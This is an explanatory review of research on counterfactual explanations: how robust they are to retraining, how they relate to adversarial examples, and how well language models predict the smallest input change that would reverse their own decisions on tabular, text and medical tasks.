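Retraining a neural network on the same data can shift its decision boundary slightly. Training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a model that is just as accurate but makes different decisions about some people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on data about breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit. They trained five networks per dataset and made 200 altered versions of each, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. Starting the training from new random numbers changed only 4.6% of predictions on average. But on the breast-cancer data, where the five original networks all had a balanced accuracy of about 97% or more, half of the answers from Wachter's method failed under this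 kind of change. Two models can give the same prediction for nearly every real case and still differ on inputs that a program has deliberately placed at the decision boundary.

"You would have got the loan with $51,000" is true of the model that made the decision, but the exact figure depends partly on chance during training.

A guarantee helps only if it covers the change to the model that happens. One robust method, APΔS, is designed for small random adjustments to a network's parameters. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of its answers survived those adjustments, but only 11% survived retraining from new random numbers. The adjustments were the mildest of the eight kinds of model change, altering less than 1% of predictions.

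RobX was the most reliable method. It runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a proposed input. If the approvals are not stable enough, it moves the proposal towards an approved case in the training data with stable approvals for similar inputs. Almost all of its answers survived every kind of change, compared with 52% to 68% for Wachter's method. On the home-equity data, the changes RobX proposed were 2.2 to 3.1 times as large as Wachter's, depending on how much stability it required.

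In Kostrzewa and Zięba's results, however, size and safety are less closely related than in the linear formula. On three of the four datasets, APΔS found smaller changes than Wachter's method, and more of them survived. Returning the nearest approved case from the training data gave large changes, but 14% to 18% of them failed on those three datasets. Some directions presumably lead away from a curved boundary faster than others. A large change can therefore still be fragile, and an ordinary search may return a change that is neither the smallest nor safe.

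### When the smallest flip means nothing

Attackers also look for small changes that flip a model's decision. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben (2020) notes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that attackers and people explaining a decision can find their inputs by solving the same optimisation problem.

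For linear models the results can be identical. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared Wachter's method with DeepFool, a standard attack. If *w* is the list of weights and *g* the number of points still missing, both methods, with suitable settings, change the input by

(*g*/‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which is the shortest straight line to the boundary. For the loan applicant, the weights are 2, 5 and −3 and the gap is 22 points. With income in thousands and no rescaling, both methods would add about $1,160 of income and 2.9 years in the job, and remove 1.7 debts. In experiments on income and bail data, the two types of method also ranked the features by size of change in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 between methods of the same family. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and their co-authors ask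 whether institutions that issue such explanations are tricking their own models.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent and attribute the difference to meaning. People understand "$5,000 more income", but not a list of adjusted pixels. Freiesleben disagrees that the two are equivalent. On his account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual explanation need not be. A classifier that never made mistakes would therefore have no adversarial examples, though it would still have a nearest input with a different decision, such as a real 9 that looks a lot like a certain 4.

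In his loan example, a bank's form asks about pets, and an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more than she has. The claim flips the decision but has no bearing on whether she will repay. If a search program returned the same change as an explanation, the explanation would be valid and perhaps minimal. A plausibility filter wouldn't catch it, since plenty of applicants have that many pets. To reject it as advice, somebody has to know that pets don't affect repayment.

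Plausibility filters help more with images than with tables that have a few meaningful columns. Freiesleben explains that the possible images vastly outnumber those a model has trained on, so a nearby input with a different label is likely to be one the model handles badly. Such inputs are less common in these tables.

### What people do with close and distant answers

Most researchers haven't checked which changes people find helpful. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey that found only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

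Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, ran an experiment as a game. Players fed a pack of aliens with leaves from five plants, and the pack grew or shrank by a rule the players had to work out. After every second round, the game showed them what they could have chosen to do better. One group saw the closest better choice, while the other saw only better choices that counted as plausible because they occurred in the training data.

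The group with the closest choices had larger packs in the last two of the twelve rounds, and by the final round the gap was about 1.1 standard deviations. The researchers had expected the plausible choices to help more. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) used the same game to show that counterfactual explanations help players more than no explanation.

This was only one experiment, with 74 players after the researchers excluded those who rushed or paid too little attention. Over the whole game, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Both groups found the explanations about equally useful, and only the group with plausible choices did better than chance at naming the plants that mattered. The closest choices therefore improved people's play without clearly improving their understanding. Kuhl and colleagues also point out that nobody knows beforehand what aliens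 eat, so "plausible" may have meant nothing to the players. Plausibility may matter more to loan applicants, who know something about incomes and jobs.

People don't seem to look for the smallest change when they make the explanations themselves. Delaney and colleagues showed people digits and doodles that an AI had misclassified and asked them to explain the errors by making counterfactual images. The participants made larger, meaningful edits that brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class, whereas standard programs are designed to produce an image just past the decision boundary. This is compatible with the alien game results, since people may prefer to give one sort of explanation and learn better from another.

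For recourse, the evidence suggests that distance is a poor guide to what people want. In a pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants chose the option with the smaller weighted distance in only 36% of cases, and neither unweighted distance nor the number of changed features matched their preferences well. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) found no explanation method that people generally preferred, regardless of how much plausibility the method built in. It gives one reason people might turn down a "small" change: a better-paid job could get an applicant her loan but come with worse health insurance.

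### Which change to hand over

Minimality matters most to people who want to know what the model does. Freiesleben argues that a change larger than necessary can include features that played no part in the decision. If an applicant is told that she would have been approved with a higher income and if she were male, she may conclude that the bank discriminates, even though the higher income alone would have been enough. A margin is less misleading, but an auditor who reads that the applicant needed $55,000 will still overestimate the bank's requirement by $4,000. If a program adds different margins for different groups, the auditor may also mistake the difference for unequal treatment. Someone checking her own file for errors doesn't need a margin either, because she isn't going to make the change.

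Recourse is different because a person may spend years on the change and get nothing if she lands just short, so a raise that is 36% larger could well be worth it. The bank can tell her that the model would have approved her at $51,000 and that $55,000 is a safer target. It could also promise to judge her by the current model for a year. That would protect her if the model is retrained, without asking more of her, but the bank would bear the cost if the old model turned out to be wrong.

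An explainer that is unsure where the boundary lies, as a language model may be about its own decisions, has a reason to suggest a change that goes past its best guess, but the margin should be no larger than its uncertainty warrants. The heart-disease patient's rating switches at a blood pressure of 110. If his readings vary with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg, a target of 100 already reduces the chance of failure to 2%. A target of 80 is six standard deviations past the boundary, and the extra 20 points add almost no safety.

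## Do language models find the smallest change when every input can be checked?

Researchers usually can't measure how much larger a language model's proposed change is than the smallest one that would flip its decision, because the model accepts any text as input and no search can cover every possible text. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by designing prediction tasks with so few possible inputs that they could run a model on all of them.

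### Mapping the whole boundary

Each of the three tasks has a few features with a limited list of values, and the dataset contains every combination of them.

| Task | Features | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age (80 values), education (24 levels) | 1,920 |
| Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | Floor area (20 values), bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4), floors (4) | 1,600 |
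| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age (11 values), sex (2), systolic blood pressure (8), cholesterol (11) | 1,936 |

A template turns each row into a few lines of English, and the model picks one of two answers. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Ask the model to decide every case in the dataset. The decisions form a complete map of its decision boundary.
2. Continue each conversation by asking the model to revise the data so that its answer would have been the other one. The prompt lists the allowed values but doesn't mention the size of the change.
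3. Go back to the first decision and, in a separate continuation, ask for the smallest revision that would change the answer.
4. Look up both revised inputs in the map.

Looking up a decision in the map replaces asking the model again in a fresh context, because the model made each decision in a separate conversation. The score doesn't depend on whether the model's predictions about real incomes or house prices are accurate, so a model with absurd predictions could still score perfectly by describing them correctly.

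The request for the smallest revision included an explicit instruction to land "just the other side of your internal decision boundary" and an explanation of how to calculate Gower's distance, the average change per feature as a share of that feature's range. Poor answers therefore can't be attributed to the model using a different definition of "small".

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic, and GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI. The DeepSeek models and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other four, including Claude with its reasoning mode off, had to give the revised data immediately because the prompts allowed no other text.

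### Scoring one house

Three scores summarise the answers. Validity is the share of all cases in which the revised input flips the model's decision. Excess distance applies to a single valid answer:

excess distance = *d*(*x*, *x′*) − *d*(*x*, *x*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *x* is the original input, *x′* is the model's answer, and *x*ₘᵢₙ is the closest input in the map that gets the other decision. Mayne and colleagues average this over the valid answers. Exact match is the share of all cases in which the model names the closest input that flips the decision. If several inputs tie for closest, any of them counts.

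In an invented example, the model prices a house with 2 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 1 floor and 3,000 sq ft below $1.5 million. The nearest house it prices above $1.5 million is identical except that its area is 6,000 sq ft. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 sq ft, so the extra 3,000 sq ft is 0.32 of the range. Averaging this with zeros for the three unchanged features gives a distance of 0.08. Three possible answers score as follows.

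| The model's answer | Distance | Valid? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 sq ft, nothing else changed | 0.08 | Yes | 0 |
| 10,000 sq ft, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors | 0.79 | Yes | 0.71 |
| 3,500 sq ft, nothing else changed | 0.01 | No | None |

Only 16 of the other 1,599 houses are closer to the original than the one with 6,000 sq ft. Ten of them differ from the original only in area, and the other six have one bedroom more or fewer and an area within 500 sq ft of the original's. If the model prices all 16 below $1.5 million, 6,000 sq ft is minimal.

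The example also shows how much the answer depends on the measure. One extra bedroom is a quarter of the range of bedrooms, so it counts as much as 2,375 sq ft. An extra floor counts as much as 3,167 sq ft. Few house buyers would agree with these equivalences, but the prompt stated them explicitly, and the model only had to apply them.

### Large changes that work, small ones that don't

When the prompt didn't mention size, the models' answers nearly always flipped the decision, but they also nearly always made a much larger change than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, most answers failed to flip the decision. Both results are averages over the seven models.

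| Task | Change requested | Validity | Excess distance of valid answers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | Smallest | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | Smallest | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any | 98% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

Across all three tasks, exact match averaged 2.9% without the request for a small change and 14.9% with it. No model got above 32% on any task.

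The results for o3 are typical of the first setting. All its answers were valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. On the income task, an excess of 0.16 is equivalent to changing age by about 25 years more than needed. On the house task, going from the smallest floor area to the largest counts for only 0.25, so an average excess of 0.42 means that o3, on average, made big changes to several features at once.

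o3 often changed the features as far as the dataset allowed. When it had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house, with 10,000 sq ft, 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms and 4 floors, in 46% of cases. On heart disease, 34% of its answers put every feature at its maximum or minimum. Extreme values are a safe way to flip a decision because changing a feature in one direction mostly moves the prediction in one direction. If a model predicts higher prices for bigger houses, the biggest house is most likely to cross any price threshold.

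The income task has no such corner, because income doesn't simply rise with age. Llama instead tended to describe a typical high earner, aged between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree. Mayne and colleagues say it is unclear why the excess is smaller on this task, but suggest it may be because the task has two features instead of four.

When asked for the smallest change that would flip their decision, the models usually proposed one that was too small. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old who left school after sixth grade and whose income the model predicts to be below $50,000. When asked for any change that would flip the decision, the model makes this person a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree, at a distance of 0.45. When asked for the smallest, it lowers the age to 55 and keeps the education the same, at a distance of 0.06, and the decision doesn't change.

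Stronger models did not consistently do better. When asked for the smallest change, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on income, at 67%, but only 18% on house prices. On house prices, o3 had the highest validity, at 40%, and 24% of its answers there matched a closest flip exactly. Gemma, the smallest model, had the highest exact-match rate of all, at 31.5% on income. In a blog post about the experiment, Mayne and colleagues describe the best models as only marginally better than weaker ones.

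DeepSeek-R1 70B's result on income doesn't fit the general pattern. When the prompt didn't mention size, its answers were valid 92.5% of the time, with an average excess of only 0.06, and it found a closest flip in 20% of cases. This was the nearest any model came to giving answers that were both valid and small. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, its validity fell to 10% and it found a closest flip in only 4% of cases.

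### Checking the distance, the wording and the randomness

Mayne and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama under three other distance measures, because a poor choice of distance could have made reasonable answers look bad. The first was the MAD-weighted distance from Wachter and colleagues, and the second used squared changes, scaled by how much each feature varies. The third compared the descriptions as text, using a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists. Under all three, every answer to the open request was valid, while 12% to 13% of answers to the request for the smallest change were valid. Asking for the smallest change reduced excess distance, as a share of the largest distance in the dataset, from 0.14 to 0.02 on the MAD-weighted measure and from 0.58 to 0.13 on the text-based one.

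The paper describes this as a check on the house-price task, but the results it lists for Gower's distance are identical to Llama's results on income. If the check used the income data, it covers the task with the smaller gap between the two settings, and the house-price result is based only on Gower's distance.

To vary the wording, o3 wrote 20 new versions of each request. Llama's behaviour on the house-price task changed only slightly between versions, and no version produced answers that were both valid and minimal. However, every version still made either the open request or the minimal one. Neither asked for a small change with enough margin to be sure of a flip, which is what a careful person would aim for if unsure of the boundary. The two requests may be the ends of a range, and the experiment did not test how well a model would do with a request in between.

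The third check concerned temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, a model always picks the most likely word. Every model ran at zero except o3, whose temperature is fixed at 1. Rerunning the others at 1 changed individual figures but not the overall pattern. For example, Gemma's validity on income under the minimal request fell from 50% to 37%.

On income, 91.4% of Llama's invalid answers stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the original question. This matters because "valid" would mean little if a model's decisions shifted whenever the question was reworded.

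### How much the scores reveal about the model's knowledge

Average excess distance makes the second setting look better than it is because it leaves out invalid answers, which have no excess distance. For o3 on house prices, the average covers every house under the open request but only 40% of houses under the minimal one, and those are probably not a random sample. Mayne and colleagues explain that the cautious edits succeed when the original input was already close to the boundary. The figures of 0.42 and 0.01 are therefore averages over different sets of houses.

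Selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Suppose o3's open answers had overshot by only 0.01 on the 40% of houses where its minimal answers worked. Its answers for the remaining 60% would then have needed an average excess of 0.69 to bring the overall figure to 0.42. On average, each of those answers would have been about as excessive as choosing the largest possible house for the small house in the example. So o3 almost certainly made smaller changes when asked to, even on the same houses, but we can't tell from the averages how much smaller.

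A harder problem is that two crude rules could produce much the same scores without any knowledge of the boundary. One rule always proposes the largest house when the price has to rise and the smallest when it has to fall. If those two houses get opposite decisions, its validity is 100% and its excess distance is very large. The other rule always adds or removes 500 sq ft. Its answers are valid only for houses right next to the boundary, but every valid answer is minimal because 500 sq ft is the smallest change available in the dataset. Its excess distance would therefore be zero, and its exact match would equal its validity.

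The rise in exact match from 2.9% to 14.9% is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because a model that only nudges the input would match the closest flip whenever the boundary was one step away. On house prices, DeepSeek-R1 32B behaves much like such a model. Only 13% of its minimal answers were valid, but nine in ten of the valid ones were exact matches.

Claude fits neither rule. When it was asked for the smallest change on the heart disease data, 77% of its answers fell short or otherwise failed, and the valid ones overshot by 0.07 on average, equivalent to 20 mmHg of blood pressure. It seems to have varied the size of its changes without matching them well to what each patient required.

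It would be more informative to measure how far each answer, valid or not, lands from the boundary. Both crude rules would do badly on this measure, because one overshoots to the far corner and the other leaves a distant house almost as far from the boundary as it was. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't separate invalid answers that just miss from those that miss by a long way. The difference matters to a user. If 6,000 sq ft is the true minimum, 5,500 is false but gives a fair idea of where the boundary is, whereas 3,500 suggests that the decision was close to flipping. The paper's plots for the income task show more of o3's answers near the boundary than Llama's, so o3's answers may reflect its decision boundary better than its 50% validity on that task implies.

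It is also a little harsh to fault the first set of answers for their size, since the prompt didn't ask for small changes. In their blog post, Mayne and colleagues accept that someone who wants a rough idea of which inputs get the other decision may not want a minimal change. A large house with many bedrooms is a fair example of an expensive house, but it gives almost no information about why the model put this particular house below $1.5 million.

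### Small tables and real decisions

The datasets are simplified versions of real ones. The income data pair every age with every level of education, so they include 17-year-olds with doctorates. The closest flip for some inputs may be a very unlikely person or house, and a model that prefers realistic answers would then make a larger change than necessary. Enlarging every part of a house together also keeps its proportions sensible. But a preference for realism can't explain why the minimal answers failed, because nearly all the realistic answers to the open request had succeeded.

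Mayne and colleagues argue that if models fail with two to four features, they will probably struggle with the dozens that a real lender or hospital uses. Some evidence for this comes from a different kind of task. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled examples and asked it to label new rows without tools. As they spread the same information over more columns, Claude's accuracy fell, while that of the eight conventional methods they tested stayed level or improved. A model that has trouble combining many columns to make a decision seems unlikely to predict exactly which change to them would reverse that decision.

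The argument is weaker in the other direction. Real users can let a model write out its reasoning, ask it follow-up questions, or give it a tool for running itself on other inputs. The experiment's prompts ruled out most of this for the four models without a reasoning stage. The other three could reason before answering, but two of them, the DeepSeek models, had the lowest validity on income when asked for the smallest change.

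### Newer models

All seven models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on models released in 2026. Repeating it would not be expensive, since each model needs to make one decision for each of the 5,456 cases in the three datasets and produce 10,912 counterfactuals, and Mayne and colleagues have published their code. Until someone repeats it, claims about current models have to rely on studies of related questions.

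The most encouraging of these shares its first author with the original experiment. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets about health, business and moral dilemmas. Each model decided a case and explained its decision in ordinary prose. Five other models then guessed how it would decide a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. To put the improvement on a common scale, the researchers divided it by the largest improvement possible:

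normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guessers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third. Explanations from the 18 models produced gains of 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decides. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five guessers to the wrong answer.

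Models could produce these results and still answer poorly about the smallest change. The similar cases came from real data and differed from the original in at most two features, and the researchers had sorted numbers into broad categories such as "normal blood pressure". An explanation that mentions high blood pressure can help someone guess what happens when the reading becomes normal without showing whether the decision switches at 125 or at 110, which is what the earlier models got wrong.

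Garnelo and Czarnecki came closer to the original design because they also mapped a model's decisions over a complete grid. In 20 tasks with two numerical features, they showed Claude Opus 4.6 sixty labelled points, had it label a grid of 400 more, and asked what rule it had used. In six tasks, both its labels and its stated rule matched the pattern behind the data. In four, the labels largely matched but the rule described a different boundary. In the other ten, neither matched. The four mixed cases are the clearest evidence that a 2026 model can label points according to one boundary and describe another. The ten are harder to interpret, because a rule that is wrong about the data might still accurately describe the model's own labels. Garnelo and Czarnecki did not ask Claude for a counterfactual, and it was learning a pattern from examples instead of drawing on what it already knew about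 houses or hearts.

Studies disagree about whether more capable models do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make minimal edits to film reviews and pairs of sentences that would change the models' own verdicts. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. These models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and started at one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas the smallest in the original experiment had 27 billion. Greater size may help weak models a great deal but strong ones very little. Mayne, Kang and their co-authors found a similar pattern in prose explanations, which improved with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the leading commercial models.

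Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give another reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem. They asked models to forecast how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving in to pushback or misusing a tool, and compared the forecasts with what the models did. The correlation was close to zero (0.04), and rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Asking the models about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior just as well (0.28). The most advanced models showed no detectable advantage in knowing themselves specifically. Forecasting how often one gives in to pushback is a different task from locating a price threshold, but if a model's knowledge of itself is mostly knowledge of AI systems in general, it is unlikely to include the floor area at which its own verdict on a house changes.

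## What happens when the question is asked about ordinary text?

Most people give a language model sentences rather than rows with a short list of allowed values. Suppose a model classifies this film review as negative: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." It then proposes an edit that would have made the verdict positive. Proving that this edit is minimal is infeasible. If it replaces three of the eleven words, researchers would have to run the model on every edit of one or two words to rule out a smaller one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are nearly 140 billion ways to replace two words in this sentence, before counting insertions and deletions. By comparison, the largest map in the tabular experiment by Mayne and colleagues had 1,936 entries.

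### Measuring closeness instead

Studies of text therefore report closeness, which is how much of the original an edit preserves. The usual measure starts from edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Kalyvas and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1:

closeness(*x*, *x′*) = 1 − edit distance(*x*, *x′*) / max(|*x*|, |*x′*|)

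The review above is an example from their prompts. One possible edit is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." It replaces four words and deletes three, so its closeness is 1 − 7/11 = 0.36. Another is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience", which replaces three words and scores 0.73.

A second measure is the cosine of the angle between the texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. Replacing "movie" with "film" barely changes the embedding, although it adds as much edit distance as replacing "dull" with "engaging".

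Neither measure gives the excess distance, because calculating it requires knowing the smallest valid edit. An edit with a closeness of 0.73 may be the smallest valid one, or changing one word may have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues caution that their scores do not show that an edit is the smallest possible in all of natural language.

Counting changed words, like counting changed features, does not show how far an edit overshoots. Replacing "dull" with "passable" and replacing it with "magnificent" both change one word, although "passable" is presumably much nearer to the line between a bad review and a good one. A one-word edit can therefore go far past that line, just as choosing the largest house in the dataset overshoots when only changed features are counted.

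### Running the model on its own edit

The standard test of validity for text comes from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* In their example, a model rejects a biology graduate for a senior software job. When asked for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer, the model replaces the biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then open a new session, paste in the edited CV and ask the original question again. If the model now answers yes, the explanation passes. They insist on a new session because a chat model with access to the earlier conversation might give the opposite answer only because that conversation had asked for it.

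Researchers asked five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change. The texts were film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice reading questions, and pairs of sentences. The researchers kept only the cases that a model had first classified correctly. Otherwise, a model that had misread a positive review as negative could have passed the test of making it negative by returning it unchanged. The counterfactuals of the largest model, Llama 2 70B, worked for film reviews but not for the other three tasks.

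These models are all several generations old now, but two of the paper's points still matter. First, a failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a valid edit. Madsen and colleagues therefore used six prompt patterns, though they argue that an ordinary user should not have to find the right one. Second, a model may be able to pass without any self-knowledge. If it imitates human judgement well enough both when classifying and when editing, its edits will flip its own decisions.

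### When the earlier conversation stays visible

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured how much difference the new session makes. They tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question, then revised the text so that its answer would change to a specified alternative. It then answered the question about the revised text twice, once in a fresh context and once with the earlier conversation still visible.

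The table gives the share of valid answers for two of the models, Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). The figures come from the February 2025 version of the paper.

| Dataset | Mistral-Small, fresh context | Mistral-Small, conversation visible | Llama, fresh context | Llama, conversation visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no decisions about a person, such as a loan | 84% | 90% | 90% | 77% |
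| Income above $50,000, from census descriptions | 53% | 99% | 67% | 99% |
| Finance tweets | 82% | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 98% | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| Pairs of sentences | 84% | 98% | 87% | 69% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0% | 86% | 13% | 61% |

The mathematics results show the effect most clearly. For these problems, the alternative answer was the model's first answer plus a random whole number from 1 to 10. In one problem, a man puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then adds enough gummy worms to double the weight. A Llama model correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it raised the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Raising it to 3.5 would have worked. Given the revised problem in a fresh context, the model answered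 26.

When given its revised problems, Mistral-Small produced the requested number 86% of the time with the conversation visible, but never in a fresh context. The visible conversation contains the requested number, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem. All seven models scored higher on mathematics when they could see the conversation.

Only the 0% figure tests the explanation, because a counterfactual explanation is a claim about how the model would have answered if it had received the revised problem instead of the original, with no earlier conversation. Likewise, the model receives the next loan applicant with a higher income as a new case, with no indication that the answer should now be yes. The 86% figure measures how often the model agrees with a number it has just seen.

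Some of the revisions behind the 0% may have failed because of arithmetic slips, since the models had to answer the mathematics problems without writing out any working. A miscalculation can make a well-designed revision invalid, or make a flawed one valid if it happens to produce the requested number. A model that could write out its working would probably do better. A specific number is also much harder to hit by luck than a yes/no decision, which a careless edit has a fair chance of flipping.

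The visible conversation can also lower the score. On four of the six datasets, Llama's edits flipped its decision less often when the conversation was visible. The conversation contains both the first decision and the request for a different one, and either could influence the second decision. Researchers therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount, and have to rerun the model in a fresh context. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues presented the work at a conference in November 2025 with the same general conclusion, that models' predictions often disagree with their own counterfactuals.

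### Film reviews, sentence pairs and ten sizes of model

Kalyvas and colleagues gave ten models two tasks, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "An animal is running outside" follows from "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field", but no longer does if "an animal" becomes "a cat". After each decision, the model edits the text as little as possible to reverse the decision, then classifies the edited text.

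The researchers compared a plain request for a minimal edit with two variations. The first kept the original decision in the conversation while the model wrote its edit. The second asked the model to list the words that had caused its decision, then change as few of them as possible. The table compares how often edits flipped the decision under the plain request and the second variation.

| Model | Reviews, plain request | Reviews, evidence first | Sentence pairs, plain request | Sentence pairs, evidence first |
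|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 4% | 22% | 11% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 46% | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 94% | 65% | 64% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 12% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 29% | 55% | 72% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 81% | 80% | 85% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 82% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 83% | 94% | 92% |

Most of the average rise of 12 points per doubling of model size comes at the smaller sizes. Llama's validity on reviews under the plain request rose 36 points between 3 and 8 billion parameters, but less than 3 points between 8 and 70 billion, which is more than three doublings. Between 32 and 72 billion, Qwen gained 2 points on reviews and lost 1 on sentence pairs. A model already at 94% can't gain another 12 points.

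Keeping the original decision in view while the model wrote its edit gave the highest validity in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The model can legitimately use that decision to write its explanation, as long as the researchers check the result in a fresh context that leaves the decision out.

When models were asked for the evidence first, their edits were usually smaller and looked more like those a person would make. To measure this resemblance, Kalyvas and colleagues used texts in which people had highlighted the passages that justified the correct label, and calculated the share of a model's edits that fell inside those passages. Asking for the evidence first gave the highest share in 15 of the 20 combinations. It also kept the edited text closest to the original in 15 of the 20.

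According to the paper, asking for the evidence first produces smaller edits but lowers validity. The table supports that for the larger Qwen models, whose evidence-first edits flipped the decision less often in all six comparisons from 14 billion parameters up (the 14B model's drop on sentence pairs disappears when rounded). Qwen 32B's edits to reviews rose in closeness from 0.74 to 0.90, and the share inside highlighted passages rose from 43% to 60%, but validity fell by 10 points, so a reader judging by appearance would have preferred the less reliable set. Over all ten models, however, asking for the evidence first gave higher validity than the plain request in 11 of the 20 combinations. With Llama 8B, closeness on reviews rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and validity rose by 14 points, so smaller edits do not always flip fewer decisions.

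Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also got mixed results from a similar request, which lowered validity in 17 of 24 comparisons for their four models with at least 24 billion parameters. On yes/no decisions about people, Llama 70B's valid edits shrank from 30% of the text to 11%, but the share of valid edits fell from 90% to 47%. The request for the smallest change had a similar effect in the tabular experiment. On pairs of sentences, though, Gemma 27B's edits became smaller and more often valid.

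### Medical exam questions

Sentiment and sentence-pair tasks are easy and have few possible answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) used 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They gave each of six models a case and another answer option, and asked it to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten question. Each request contained a single message, so the model presumably did not see the earlier exchange when it answered again.

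The paper counts an edit as valid only if it changes the answer to the named option and is plausible and limited in scope, which is a stricter standard than the other studies use. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25%) were valid. In another 385 the answer stayed the same, and in 175 it changed but the edit altered more of the case than necessary. Most of the rest restated the desired answer instead of changing any clinical facts. If validity means only that the decision flips, at least 403 attempts (45%) were valid, but more than two-fifths of those made larger edits than necessary. The same request thus produced both failures found in the tabular experiment.

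In one successful case, a 50 kg patient needs a loading dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose is 60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units. The model doubled the patient's weight, which doubles the dose to the requested 3,000 units. This counts as a small change here because it alters only one fact. In a failed case, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a young patient with inflamed bowels from male to female, but the answer stayed the same.

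These numbers are rough. GPT-4o mini made most of the plausibility judgements, including those of its own edits, and no clinician checked them. The medical models also ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers could vary from one run to the next. In a separate test, the researchers added an opening such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to otherwise unchanged questions. This changed 20% of the answers overall and 59% of those from OpenBioLLM 8B. Some openings contradicted the case, such as when the description that followed was of a 25-year-old woman, but with answers this unstable, some flips would probably have happened whatever the model had edited. These accidental flips are less likely to count as successes because the answer had to change to one particular option.

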